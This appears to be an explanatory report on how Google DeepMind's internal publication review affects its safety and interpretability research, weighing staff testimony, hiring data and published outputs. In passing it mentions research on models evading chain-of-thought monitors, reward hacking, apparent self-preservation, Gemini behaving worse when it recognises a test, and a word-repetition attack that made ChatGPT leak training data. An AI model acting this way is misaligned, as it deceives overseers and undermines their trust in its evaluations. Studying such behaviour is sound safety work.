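# Publishing AI safety and interpretability research at Google DeepMind

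## Google DeepMind's safety teams and how their work reaches the public

Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot. It also employs researchers who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Some test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Others work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. They all need the company's internal approval, called publication review in this report, before they can release a paper, a post, code or model weights. Google reportedly tightened that review as the laboratory began to compete commercially, and reportedly waits six months before releasing any paper it judges useful to rivals. Outsiders can't easily tell how the tighter rules have affected safety research, because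 Google keeps most of its review decisions private.

DeepMind began in London in 2010, when many people saw general AI as a "farfetched science fiction technology", its co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled in a message to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023). Google bought the company in 2014 but, according to TIME, gave it a high degree of independence from its California headquarters for years. DeepMind's leaders sought more autonomy in 2021 but failed to get it. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research team, and made the combined laboratory responsible for Gemini. Google said the merger would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". By 2024 Hassabis was telling Bloomberg about learning to launch products, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

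The merger created a conflict between publishing research and competing commercially. Publishing early and in full helps a laboratory that depends on its scientific reputation, but it can hurt one whose models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, since a rival may use a published method without having paid for the research. Google has reasons both to publish safety work and to withhold it. Much of this work is of little use to a competitor, and Google has some reason to want other companies to adopt it. But some of it depends on knowing how Google trains Gemini, and some of it contains unfavorable findings about Gemini.

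The pressure has continued. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a memo to staff quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu put the Gemini roadmap first and called for "absolute intention and velocity". *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cited anonymous engineers who feared that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson replied that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

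### Who does the safety work

Rohin Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), which *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes as the laboratory's main team for technical research on keeping AI from threatening humanity's survival. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Part of the team studies how to monitor AI agents, mainly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Another part looks for ways a weak overseer, such as a human rater with an AI assistant, can judge the work of a stronger system. The team also does theoretical research on what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals.

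A newer line of work, which ASAT calls Deep Alignment, brings the team closer to the commercial product. ASAT used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini because it thought they were poor analogies for future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think current models are similar enough to future ones for the work to carry over, so members of the team help change how Google trains Gemini. This research is harder to publish without revealing something to competitors.

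Neel Nanda leads ASAT's interpretability team. According to his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, the team tries to use the internals of models to make them safer, for instance by detecting deception or monitoring deployed systems for harmful behaviour. Since mid-2024, he has moved from basic science towards practical problems like these.

Frontier safety means assessing severe risks from Google's strongest models and preparing safeguards. ASAT did much of this work in 2024, but by July 2026 the work had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google", according to Shah and Farquhar. Partner teams developed the tests for harmful manipulation and cyberattacks, and Google's security staff help build the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. As a result, no single researcher can speak for all of the company's safety results. When an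 interviewer asked Shah about the persuasion tests in a Gemini report, he said that another team had run them and that he could not say much.

The responsibility team is a separate group of roughly 90 people. Its members tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. This work overlaps with frontier safety, and the team names are easy to confuse. The "AI safety team" in the headline of DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) is the responsibility team, not ASAT. Google was moving the responsibility team out of the laboratory in early September. Two years earlier, the company had announced the opposite move in *Building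 for our AI future*, bringing Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

### An advisory role

In an interview published in 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, Rob Wiblin asked Shah the question listeners had sent in most often, which was whether the safety team has a hard veto over training or deploying a future AGI. Shah answered that, formally, the team's role is advisory. If Shah thinks something is wrong, Shah tells Anca Dragan, Shah's manager. If Dragan agrees, she recommends to the next level up that the launch not go ahead. If Pichai then disagrees, Pichai's decision stands.

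Dragan had started as head of safety and by the time of the interview was co-leading Gemini's post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. The safety team therefore reached executives through someone who was also responsible for shipping a model. Shah saw this as a source of influence. He also objected to the premise of the question, which he thought treated the safety team and the company as adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information. Listeners who don't already trust those decision makers will find this less reassuring than Shah does. His proposed remedy for distrust is outside auditors with good access.

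Shah was talking about launching models and did not say who approves papers. He was also speaking for himself, not for Google. But it would be odd if a team that cannot stop a launch could overrule the company on releasing a paper, so presumably someone other than ASAT's researchers decides whether their work is published.

Two internal councils may also have a say. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, which analyses risks and recommends safety measures. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates AGI research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. In April 2025 the second council was chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility. Its ethical review is different from deciding whether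 a paper would help a competitor, but the same work could face both.

### The routes out of the company

Findings leave Google DeepMind by several routes, and they differ a good deal in what an outsider can learn from them.

| Route | Main readers | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Other researchers, including those who build similar tests | Methods and results in enough detail to build on |
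| Forum or blog post | The AI safety community | Early findings, failed approaches, plans and opinions |
| Open weights and code | Researchers who want to run their own experiments | The workings of the released model or tool, but little about Gemini |
| Safety framework | Policy specialists and watchdogs | Which severe risks Google plans to test for, and what it intends to do about them |
| Frontier safety report | Policy specialists, bloggers, journalists | Google's formal judgement on one model, with selected results |
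| Model card | Users and commentators on launch day | A short account of a model's tests and limits |
| Briefing to governments | Public AI safety and security institutes | Potentially more than any public document, but only to officials |
| Advice on outside projects | The same readers as for papers | Which questions the team thinks worth studying |

Shah distinguishes papers from the documents that accompany a model. A paper lets other people understand an evaluation and build on it. A frontier safety report is mainly meant to record that the company has formally judged a model safe to release, not to let outsiders check the work. It is also what he calls a "megaphone" for points the team wants to attach Google's name to, such as the value of a legible chain of thought.

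Wiblin pressed Shah on this, arguing that commentators want to use the reports to hold the company to account, and that they treat its candour now as the best available guide to how it will behave once its models are dangerous. He added that people read the model card because a launch excites them, but do not read papers. Shah replied that he had asked policy specialists what they used the reports for. Some valued the detail on how Google tests for particular risks, but when he mentioned that a paper gave more of that detail, most had not heard of it. He took this as a sign that the detail mattered less to them than they said. It is at least as good evidence that people can fail to read a published finding even when they want the information.

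Papers also come late, which can happen without any reviewer delaying them. Shah spoke of a "substantial lag" between when an evaluation is good enough to inform a decision and when it is stable and tested enough to write up. During that time, the company may rely on a test that nobody outside can examine.

Posts are quicker to publish than papers, and they can report results too slight to fill one. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an outside survey of safety research, lists a 2025 post in which the lab's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, then its main research tool, and said it would put less effort into them. Reading the post could save competitors and newcomers some work.

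Google is cautious in a different way about the wording of its safety framework. Shah said the company is "very paranoid about commitments" and about any public statement of what it is doing. The first version of the framework never used the word "commit". Shah sees this caution as a reason to trust what the company does put in writing, but it also gives the company a reason to leave out anything it isn't sure it will continue.

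Governments receive briefings, so officials may know of a result that is missing from the public record, and there may be a sound safety reason not to publish it. Shah said that the American and British AI institutes see more of the companies than the public does. He would rather have auditors examine individual test questions and how Google graded the answers than publish more scores, which mean little on their own. He also warned that much of what Google learns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is itself hazardous, and that many outside evaluators could not guard it as well as Google can.

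The last route involves little of Google's confidential information. Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of outside work that ASAT advised on in two years, and Nanda alone has mentored about 50 MATS scholars. Outside researchers sometimes pursue questions that began inside the company. After the team traced an apparent case of self-preservation in a model to ambiguous instructions, it supervised outside researchers who were developing methods for investigating such cases. These projects add to what the public knows about AI safety, but their number is weak evidence about how freely employees can publish findings on Gemini.

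### Three ways review could have treated safety work

Google could have exempted safety research from the tighter review, put it through the same process as everything else, or examined it more closely. Each approach would produce different evidence.

If safety papers were exempt, they would appear soon after they were finished, even when they contained something useful to a competitor, while comparable papers on generative AI waited. Staff would remember a lighter process for safety papers, or could point to a rule exempting them. Unflattering results about Gemini would come out about as readily as flattering ones.

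If reviewers treated safety papers like any others, approval would depend on a paper's content, not on whether its title included the word "safety". A theoretical paper, or a study of an open-weight model such as Gemma, whose parameters anyone can download, would pass fairly easily. A paper on how post-training shapes Gemini's safety would face the same obstacles as any other paper on post-training, including the reported six-month wait where it applied.

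Closer examination would be visible mainly when a finding could embarrass Google or attract regulators. Authors would report extra rounds of approval and requests for softer wording. They would find it easier to publish a flaw in another company's model than the same flaw in Gemini. Favorable findings about Gemini's safety would be published sooner than unfavorable ones.

Many releases, such as a free interpretability tool for Gemma, are consistent with safety research being exempt from publication restrictions, treated like other research, or reviewed more closely. Safety papers with commercial value can help show whether the research is exempt or treated equally, and papers that report bad news about Gemini can help show whether it is reviewed more closely. The answer may still differ by subject, with theory published freely and weapons tests reviewed closely.

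Counting papers will not settle it either, because ASAT's priorities have changed. Shah and Farquhar say the team now focuses more on "landing things in production", and Shah told Wiblin that over the past year or two it had more need of people who would implement the obvious safeguard than of people who wanted to write "a cool research paper" about the ideal one. A team with those priorities would publish less under any review process. Review could also suppress more work than rejected drafts would show, because researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper.

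## What staff and the company have said about paper review

The most detailed account of the tighter review is a *Financial Times* article from 1 April 2025, which Ars Technica also carried. In it, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported that Google DeepMind was holding back research to keep its edge over competitors. Seven current and former research scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to them. DeepMind had reviewed papers before its 2023 merger with Google Brain, but the scientists said the process had since become harder to get through.

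Google had in mind the painful example of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Its researchers published the design in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it, as Márquez points out in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One current researcher told the *Financial Times* that they could not imagine the company releasing such a paper now.

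### The embargo and the extra approvals

According to the newspaper, researchers had to wait six months before releasing a "strategic" paper on generative AI, and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes the latter as a requirement for multiple approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives the wait as "up to" six months, which would make six months the maximum rather than a fixed term. It isn't clear who decides that a paper is strategic, or whether the six months start when researchers finish the work or when reviewers approve it.

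The strategic label could easily cover safety research, since almost any study of how a chatbot behaves is research on generative AI. Nanda, who leads ASAT's interpretability team, has argued that good safety work usually makes a model more useful. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that getting a model to do what people want is "incredibly commercially useful". If he is right, reviewers are more likely to label better safety papers strategic. Six months is also a long wait for a study of one Gemini model, because Google may replace the model before the study appears.

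The seven scientists did not all vouch for everything in the article. Some of its most striking claims rest on one person.

| Claim in the *Financial Times* | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Vetting is tougher and publishing is harder | Seven current and former research scientists |
| The laboratory is most reluctant to release papers that help competitors or make Gemini look bad | Three former researchers |
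| Authors often have to persuade several colleagues | Two people with knowledge of the matter |
| DeepMind stopped research that compared Gemini unfavourably with rivals | One current employee |
| DeepMind blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT | The same employee |
| DeepMind does not block papers on security vulnerabilities | A person close to DeepMind |

DeepMind replied on the record that it remained committed to publishing research. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company said it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In its reply, DeepMind did not dispute the embargo or treat safety research as a separate case.

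The person close to DeepMind also said the changes were meant to help researchers who had grown frustrated at spending time on work that the company would then refuse to release for strategic or competitive reasons. The laboratory still published hundreds of papers a year, the person added. In effect, the person conceded that the company turns down research for competitive reasons, and defended the new process as a way of telling researchers sooner. Refusing work earlier may well be kinder to them, though it leaves less of a record.

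### The comparison that made Gemini look bad

The current employee said that DeepMind had stopped publication of research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. Later summaries mostly left out safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions only "weaker performance" by Google's models. ITdaily refers to comparisons that put Gemini in a bad light, and Nolan to work that could expose "product weaknesses". Someone who read only these versions could reasonably think the story was about benchmark scores.

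The original wording covers safety, but loosely. The study may have measured both capability and safety, or only one of them, with the employee summarising it broadly. The newspaper did not identify the paper, its authors or the test they used. It therefore reported a refusal that may have involved a safety finding, but did not document Google suppressing one.

Reviewers can also have good reasons to block a comparison. The authors may have tested an old version of Gemini against a newer version of GPT-4, or given one model better instructions than the other. It would help to know whether the reviewers raised such objections, and whether they had approved a comparison that had the same faults but favored Gemini. It would also help to know whether the authors could have published by removing Gemini's name, because that would mean the reviewers were probably objecting to the embarrassment.

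The three former researchers separately described a general reluctance to publish work that cast Gemini in a negative light. This makes the employee's story more believable, but they did not confirm the incident itself.

If the tendency is real, it also makes the published results misleading as a group. Suppose Google's researchers run ten fair comparisons, Gemini loses six, and reviewers release only the four wins. Every published result is accurate, but a reader who sees all of them will conclude that Gemini never loses. This is a good reason to rely more on outside testers for safety comparisons, since they don't need Google's permission to publish.

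### The paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities

The same employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper revealing vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. ITdaily refers to more than one publication, but the *Financial Times* described one paper.

A paper on ChatGPT's flaws would have embarrassed Google's main competitor and need not have revealed anything about Gemini, so simple commercial self-interest doesn't explain this refusal. The reported worry was apparently about relations between the companies. If each published attacks on the other's products, both would have more bad news to answer. An agreement not to publish such papers would suit both companies, but their users would learn less about the flaws in either product.

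The person close to DeepMind rejected this account, saying that DeepMind does not block papers about security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy. Researchers must first tell the company whose system is flawed and give it a chance to fix the problem.

DeepMind researchers had published a paper of this kind. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce passages of its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August 2023 and published in late November, after the customary 90 days. The company's description of its policy was therefore accurate at least once, but it may not have been accurate on every later occasion, particularly if the rules had since tightened.

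The two accounts could also both be sincere, since an author who hears "not yet" during a disclosure period may tell a friend that management has blocked the paper. In a disclosure delay, though, somebody has told OpenAI about the flaw, and the authors may publish after a set date whether or not OpenAI has fixed it. If nobody contacted OpenAI, or if the paper stayed unpublished long after a fix, disclosure can't be the explanation. A reviewer's message about how OpenAI would react to the paper would also be evidence against a disclosure delay. Someone with the correspondence could check these things, but none of it is public. The employee was specific about the motive, which gives that account some weight, while the company's defender described a general policy and did not explain what had happened to this paper.

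### The 2020 dispute at Google Research

Google had faced a similar argument earlier in Google Research, which then included Brain. In December 2020, Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that the company had introduced a "sensitive topics" review that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying topics such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

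Earlier that month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had sent the paper for review only a day before the deadline and had ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased.

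Dean's objection shows how hard it can be to tell a complaint about quality from a complaint about tone. Asking for citations to newer research is a normal part of reviewing, but in this case the citations would also have made Google's technology look better. The reviewers' comments on the Gemini comparison, if they are ever published, may be just as hard to classify.

The precedent makes extra scrutiny of critical research at DeepMind more plausible but doesn't establish it, because it involved a different part of Google and different topics, more than two years before the merger. The evidence for that earlier review is stronger than any that outsiders have for the two refusals reported in 2025, because Reuters had internal documents.

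### Researchers who have spoken under their own names

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the ChatGPT paper, announced in March 2025 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) he called the position he took at Google Brain in 2018 a dream job and praised Brain as a place to do research "in an open environment". He wrote that the most important change since then was the merger with DeepMind. Willison, in a post also called *Career Update*, says that Carlini left partly because he was frustrated by the friction he met in publishing his research after the merger.

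Carlini's complaint is better evidence than most of what the *Financial Times* had, because he signed it and his former colleagues could have contradicted him. He also wrote it about four weeks before the newspaper's story, so he wasn't joining a public dispute. He studies adversarial machine learning, or how attackers can make models misbehave, which is close to the safety teams' work. But he was moving to a competitor, and his complaint doesn't show that security papers were harder to publish than other papers. Everyone working on language models may have had the same difficulty.

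Shah, who leads ASAT and is still at the company, has said less. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he wanted to continue publishing papers about evaluations "where we can", but he did not say what might stop him. It could be competitive review, but it could equally be the hazards of publishing weapons tests or the time it takes to turn a working test into a paper, both of which he discussed in the interview.

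Shah also mentioned an argument for secrecy that doesn't depend on profit. Some people worried about AI risk think companies should keep their algorithmic advances from spreading. He said he was fairly uncertain about this, but that anyone who takes the idea seriously has to weigh what a company shares against the chance of a leak. A safety researcher and a product manager could therefore both support an embargo on papers about how Google trains Gemini, for different reasons, so it is risky to assume that the safety teams resent the rules.

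Shah sounded as though he expected little trouble publishing the particular papers he discussed. He predicted that one, on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, would be out before the interview was. That paper describes a calculation that works for any model architecture, so it was an easy case for a reviewer worried about Gemini's secrets. He also expected colleagues on another team to publish their persuasion tests, probably in 2026. Shah thinks the laboratory's safety papers get less attention than they might because the team has historically worked in London, away from the word of mouth in the San Francisco Bay Area. Outsiders who think the team publishes little may therefore have missed some of its papers.

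Nanda has been more direct about the industry. In comments on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that frontier laboratories rarely share research that improves their best models, but that many "are still good about publishing commercially useful safety work". He came close to saying that safety papers get easier treatment than capabilities papers, but he also said that practice varied between companies, and he did not say where Google stood.

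Nanda was responding to a comparison of the companies based on their publications, which he thought was misleading. He said Google DeepMind does much more work unrelated to its chatbot than its competitors do, and that "publishing science stuff is fine". Safety papers can therefore make up a small share of its output even if the company releases them freely. His remark also casts doubt on a prediction by Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian company Iris.ai. She said in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules. If Nanda is right, the restrictions fall mainly on research about language models, which includes most safety research.

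In the September 2025 interview, Nanda said that the safety team has "quite a lot of autonomy" over what it works on. He was discussing only the choice of projects, not the freedom to publish results. He also mentioned that the evaluations Gemini's developers care about "aren't always public".

His description of how large organisations make decisions may be more useful here, though he said it was not about DeepMind specifically. He said that different people each protect something the organisation values, and that disagreements go up the hierarchy until they reach someone senior enough to settle them. If paper review works like this, each added approver is another person who can object. If five approvers each passed 90% of papers and decided independently, only about 59% of papers would get past all five. Real approvers would often agree, so the loss would be smaller, but a number of papers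 could still fail without anyone at Google having a policy against them.

Google has not published any formal exemption for safety papers. Safety researchers may in practice get quicker approval or a sympathetic reviewer, but Google has not promised this in any public document, and no named employee has publicly described how it would work.

### How much the testimony can establish

Seven scientists' accounts are enough to show that a rule exists, particularly when the company doesn't deny it, but far too few to establish how often reviewers refuse a paper. The *Financial Times* described two refusals, and the person close to DeepMind spoke of hundreds of publications a year. Those numbers don't give a refusal rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many papers researchers submitted or abandoned.

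An outsider would need the number of submissions and refusals, both for safety papers and for all other papers, to find out whether safety work fares worse in review. Even then, reviewers might refuse safety papers less often only because more of them are about theory or open-weight models, and so reveal less about Gemini. A fair test would compare papers that reveal similar amounts about Gemini.

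The staff who have described paper review have interests of their own. Former staff can speak more freely, but they remember the rules as they were when they left, and several have joined competitors. A researcher whose paper failed review may also judge the reviewer's motives more harshly than the reviewer would. Current staff know the present process, but they need approval for their next paper and may own shares in the company. They may also face legal limits on criticising the company, which *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports as a grievance among London staff. Researchers whose papers passed review without difficulty had little reason to talk to journalists.

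With those allowances, the claims about tougher review and an embargo on strategic papers are well supported. Several people separately described a reluctance to publish work that makes Gemini look bad, so that claim has decent support too. The claim that reviewers stopped a safety finding about Gemini rests on one unnamed employee and one ambiguous sentence.

### Did the rules drive researchers away?

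Some of the newspaper's sources said the review had contributed to departures. One former researcher called being unable to publish a "career killer", which is plausible for people who are hired based on their publications. Nanda describes a paper as a "portable credential", valuable wherever its author wrote it.

In August 2026 Nolan reported figures on hiring and departures at Google DeepMind. They came from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two for each one who left. In 2022–23 it made 49% of all such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki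 used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies and may have missed some.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers said the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The timing is only weak evidence that the rules caused the decline. The ratio starts from the quarter of the merger, when the laboratory also began to reorganise around Gemini. Since then, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by roughly 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, compared with 27% at DeepMind. A company's share of hiring can fall sharply in those conditions even if it hires as many people as before.

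The five current and former employees who discussed the departures with Nolan gave other reasons. They mentioned large cash offers, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) had reported that staff were angry about defence contracts and that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. One former engineer complained to Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory suddenly found themselves building products, though someone could feel that way without having had a paper refused.

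The publication theory also fits poorly with where people went. If Nanda is right that none of the big labs publish most of their language model research, a researcher who wanted to publish new training methods would gain little by moving from Google to OpenAI. A security researcher like Carlini might gain more.

The breakdown by field fits somewhat better with the theory that an embargo on generative AI papers is putting people off. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, while the laboratory gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. But the same pattern could appear if competitors were paying the most for language model specialists while Google expanded in robotics. The AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, and 13 of them have left, although they worked in a field where, according to Nanda, publishing is still fine.

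The figures Nolan reports do not separate safety researchers from other staff, so they can't show whether the safety teams lost people faster than the rest of the laboratory.

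## What the safety teams published and left unpublished, 2024–2026

ASAT has twice summarised its published research, which is easier to count than research that was refused publication. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), first posted on 20 August 2024, covered 2023 and the first part of 2024. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar published another summary covering the nearly two years since. It isn't clear when the six-month embargo began, so the two summaries don't cleanly separate the periods before and after it.

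### The two summaries compared

The 2024 summary includes 19 outputs and the 2026 summary includes 32, counting each paper, post, tool and version of the safety framework once. The count leaves out talks, podcasts, papers by partner teams or outside collaborators, and the safety reports that accompany models. It could easily be off by two or three, because the summaries mention some outputs without giving a title.

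| Area | 2024 summary | 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Frontier safety | 4 | 4 |
| Amplified oversight (helping weak overseers judge strong systems) | 2 | 3 |
| Causal theory of agents | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring and control of AI agents | 0 | 8 |
| Tests of whether models are aligned | 0 | 4 |
| Deep Alignment (changing how Google trains Gemini) | 0 | 3 |
| Overall research plans | 0 | 2 |
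| Other | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 32 |

All of the growth came from the newer areas. Output rose from about one item a month to about 1.4, so there is no sign that tighter review reduced the total. But the team also grew, by 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024. Even if it stopped growing in August 2024, its average size was about 40% larger in the second period than in the first, so output per person was probably flat.

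The team also chose what to include in both lists. Shah and colleagues described the 2024 summary as covering "some key work", and many smaller results never become papers. For instance, Lewis Smith and others on the interpretability team posted research snippets that they didn't think were a good fit for a paper.

The type of work also changed. In 2024 the team planned to do mostly research, rethinking its overall approach to AGI safety and training models to debate each other. By 2026 it was focusing more on getting safeguards into production. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) expected a growing share of the team's effort to go into implementation.

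ASAT advised on more than 70 outside projects, over twice the number of its own outputs in the 2026 count. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) wrote that about ten team members did substantial mentoring, and that over a year they supervised roughly 50 outside researchers who produced about 25 papers. Shah wanted in-house projects to be ones that Google would eventually adopt or that needed something only a frontier laboratory has, such as the weights of the best models or confidential knowledge. If a colleague wanted to do other important work, Shah was more likely to suggest an outside collaboration.

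Because of this policy, many of the projects that are easiest to publish are probably done outside the company. The projects that stay in-house are more likely to involve Google's secrets, so the share of in-house work that is published could fall even if reviewers never changed their standards.

### Published work that reviewers might have refused

Nolan and Sherwood News together repeat the three reported grounds for refusing publication: a paper could help rivals, make Gemini look bad or expose a rival's flaws. If these grounds always blocked publication, no paper that met any of them would have come out.

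The table below applies three criteria to 18 outputs, chosen to cover most areas of both summaries. An output counts as useful to rivals if it explains how to train a commercial model or run a safeguard in a commercial product. It counts as unfavourable to Gemini if it reports Gemini behaving worse than users would want. It counts as exposing a rival's flaws if it reports a weakness in a competitor's product. A test, a theory or a tool for an open-weight model does not meet any of these criteria by itself. The coding relies on how Shah and his co-authors describe each output.

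"By" marks the latest possible release date where the exact one is uncertain, and a dash means that the summaries don't specify a model.

| Output | Released | Model studied | Reported ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* | By August 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | None |
| Gated SAEs | By August 2024 | Gemma 7B | None |
| Gemma Scope | By August 2024 | Gemma 2 | None |
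| Debate experiments without extra training | By August 2024 | — | None |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | 2 April 2025 | No model | None |
| MONA, a training method against reward hacking | By April 2025 | — | Doubtful |
| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | About 30 November 2025 | No model | None |
| *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* | By April 2026 | — | None |
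| *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* | By April 2026 | — | None |
| Opaque serial depth, a measure of unwritten reasoning | By July 2026 | Any architecture | None |
| *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* | By July 2026 | DiffusionGemma | None |
| *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* | By July 2026 | Gemini | Useful to rivals |
| *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* | By July 2026 | — | Useful to rivals |
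| Synthetic document finetuning for positive traits | By July 2026 | — | Useful to rivals |
| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* | By July 2026 | Gemini | Useful to rivals |
| Study of apparent self-preservation | By July 2026 | — | None |
| Gemma Scope 2 | By July 2026 | Gemma 3 | None |
| *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* | By July 2026 | Gemini | Unfavourable to Gemini |

The April 2025 dates come from an announcement by Google DeepMind (2025), which treated MONA as existing work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk dated 1 December, Nanda (2025) said he had published two posts on the subject the day before. The April 2026 limits come from Shallow Review's entry on Google DeepMind.

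Of the 18 outputs, four are useful to rivals, one is unfavourable to Gemini, none exposes a rival's flaws, one is a doubtful case, and the other twelve meet none of the grounds.

MONA's coding is doubtful because it is a training method, but it is unclear from the summary whether Google or anyone else would want it for a commercial product. The paper on filters is a closer call than the table suggests. It explains why a standard way of cleaning up data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers) fails, so a competitor would mainly save the time it would have spent on the same mistake. The study of how SFT shapes Gemini's safety could also belong under "unfavourable", depending on which properties it found. The one paper coded as unfavourable found that Gemini behaved worse when it recognised a test, but gives the mild explanation that Gemini took the test to be about strategic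 ability.

A broader rule that counted any generative AI research as useful to rivals would cover nearly every row, and the table would make it look as if Google routinely publishes strategic safety work. The narrow rule is better here because it picks out the papers a product manager would have had a reason to stop.

Even under the narrow rule, five outputs were published despite meeting a reported ground for refusal, so Google does not block all such work. The table lists only published work, so it can't show whether Google approves most of what teams submit. It also doesn't show what reviewers asked authors to remove. Shah and Farquhar write that the probes paper contains "some of our learnings" and that the team has written about "some of" its work on post-training.

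The absence of papers on rivals' flaws is weak evidence that publication rules prevented them. ASAT mostly studies its own company's models and the general theory of alignment, so it might not have written such a paper whatever the rules were. Security researchers such as Carlini, who worked outside ASAT, had more reason to write one.

### Work the team says is unpublished

The 2026 summary mentions two bodies of unpublished work. One is the recent empirical research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide who is right. Most of the effort on amplified oversight goes into this research. The other is most of the team's work on mitigations, meaning safeguards against misuse and other severe harms.

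Shah and Farquhar say that the debate work "has not been published yet" and link to a talk about it. The "yet" suggests that they expect to publish, and the most likely reason for the wait is that they haven't finished. In August 2024 the team was training models to be better judges and planned to train the debaters next, and nearly two years then passed without a public result. They seem less likely to be holding back a weak result out of embarrassment, since the team had already published debate experiments that went worse than theory predicted. Commercial sensitivity is possible, because a method that gives strong models better feedback could also make them more useful, but nobody on the team has given this as a reason.

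The 2026 summary gives no reason for not publishing the mitigations, but there is an older explanation in the LessWrong comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. A reader asked in 2024 why the team didn't do more research on practical safeguards. The reply was that Google DeepMind does a lot of this work, mostly in other teams, but usually doesn't publish it because putting existing techniques into practice "doesn't really lend itself to paper publications".

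That reason is believable. Carlini, who left over publication and has no motive to excuse Google, says something similar about his new employer, where some people's job is to apply what the research community already knows and, in his view, not all of them should be publishing. But the reason doesn't cover every case, since the probes paper began as production work and turned out to contain enough new material to publish. Work on other safeguards may too.

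Security is another plausible reason, since a detailed account of how Google detects misuse would help people evade it. So is a shortage of time, given how much effort the team now puts into implementation. Both are inferences. The only explanation from someone speaking for the work is that the work is operational, and that explanation was given two years before the statement it would have to explain.

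### Why a publication list cannot give a refusal rate

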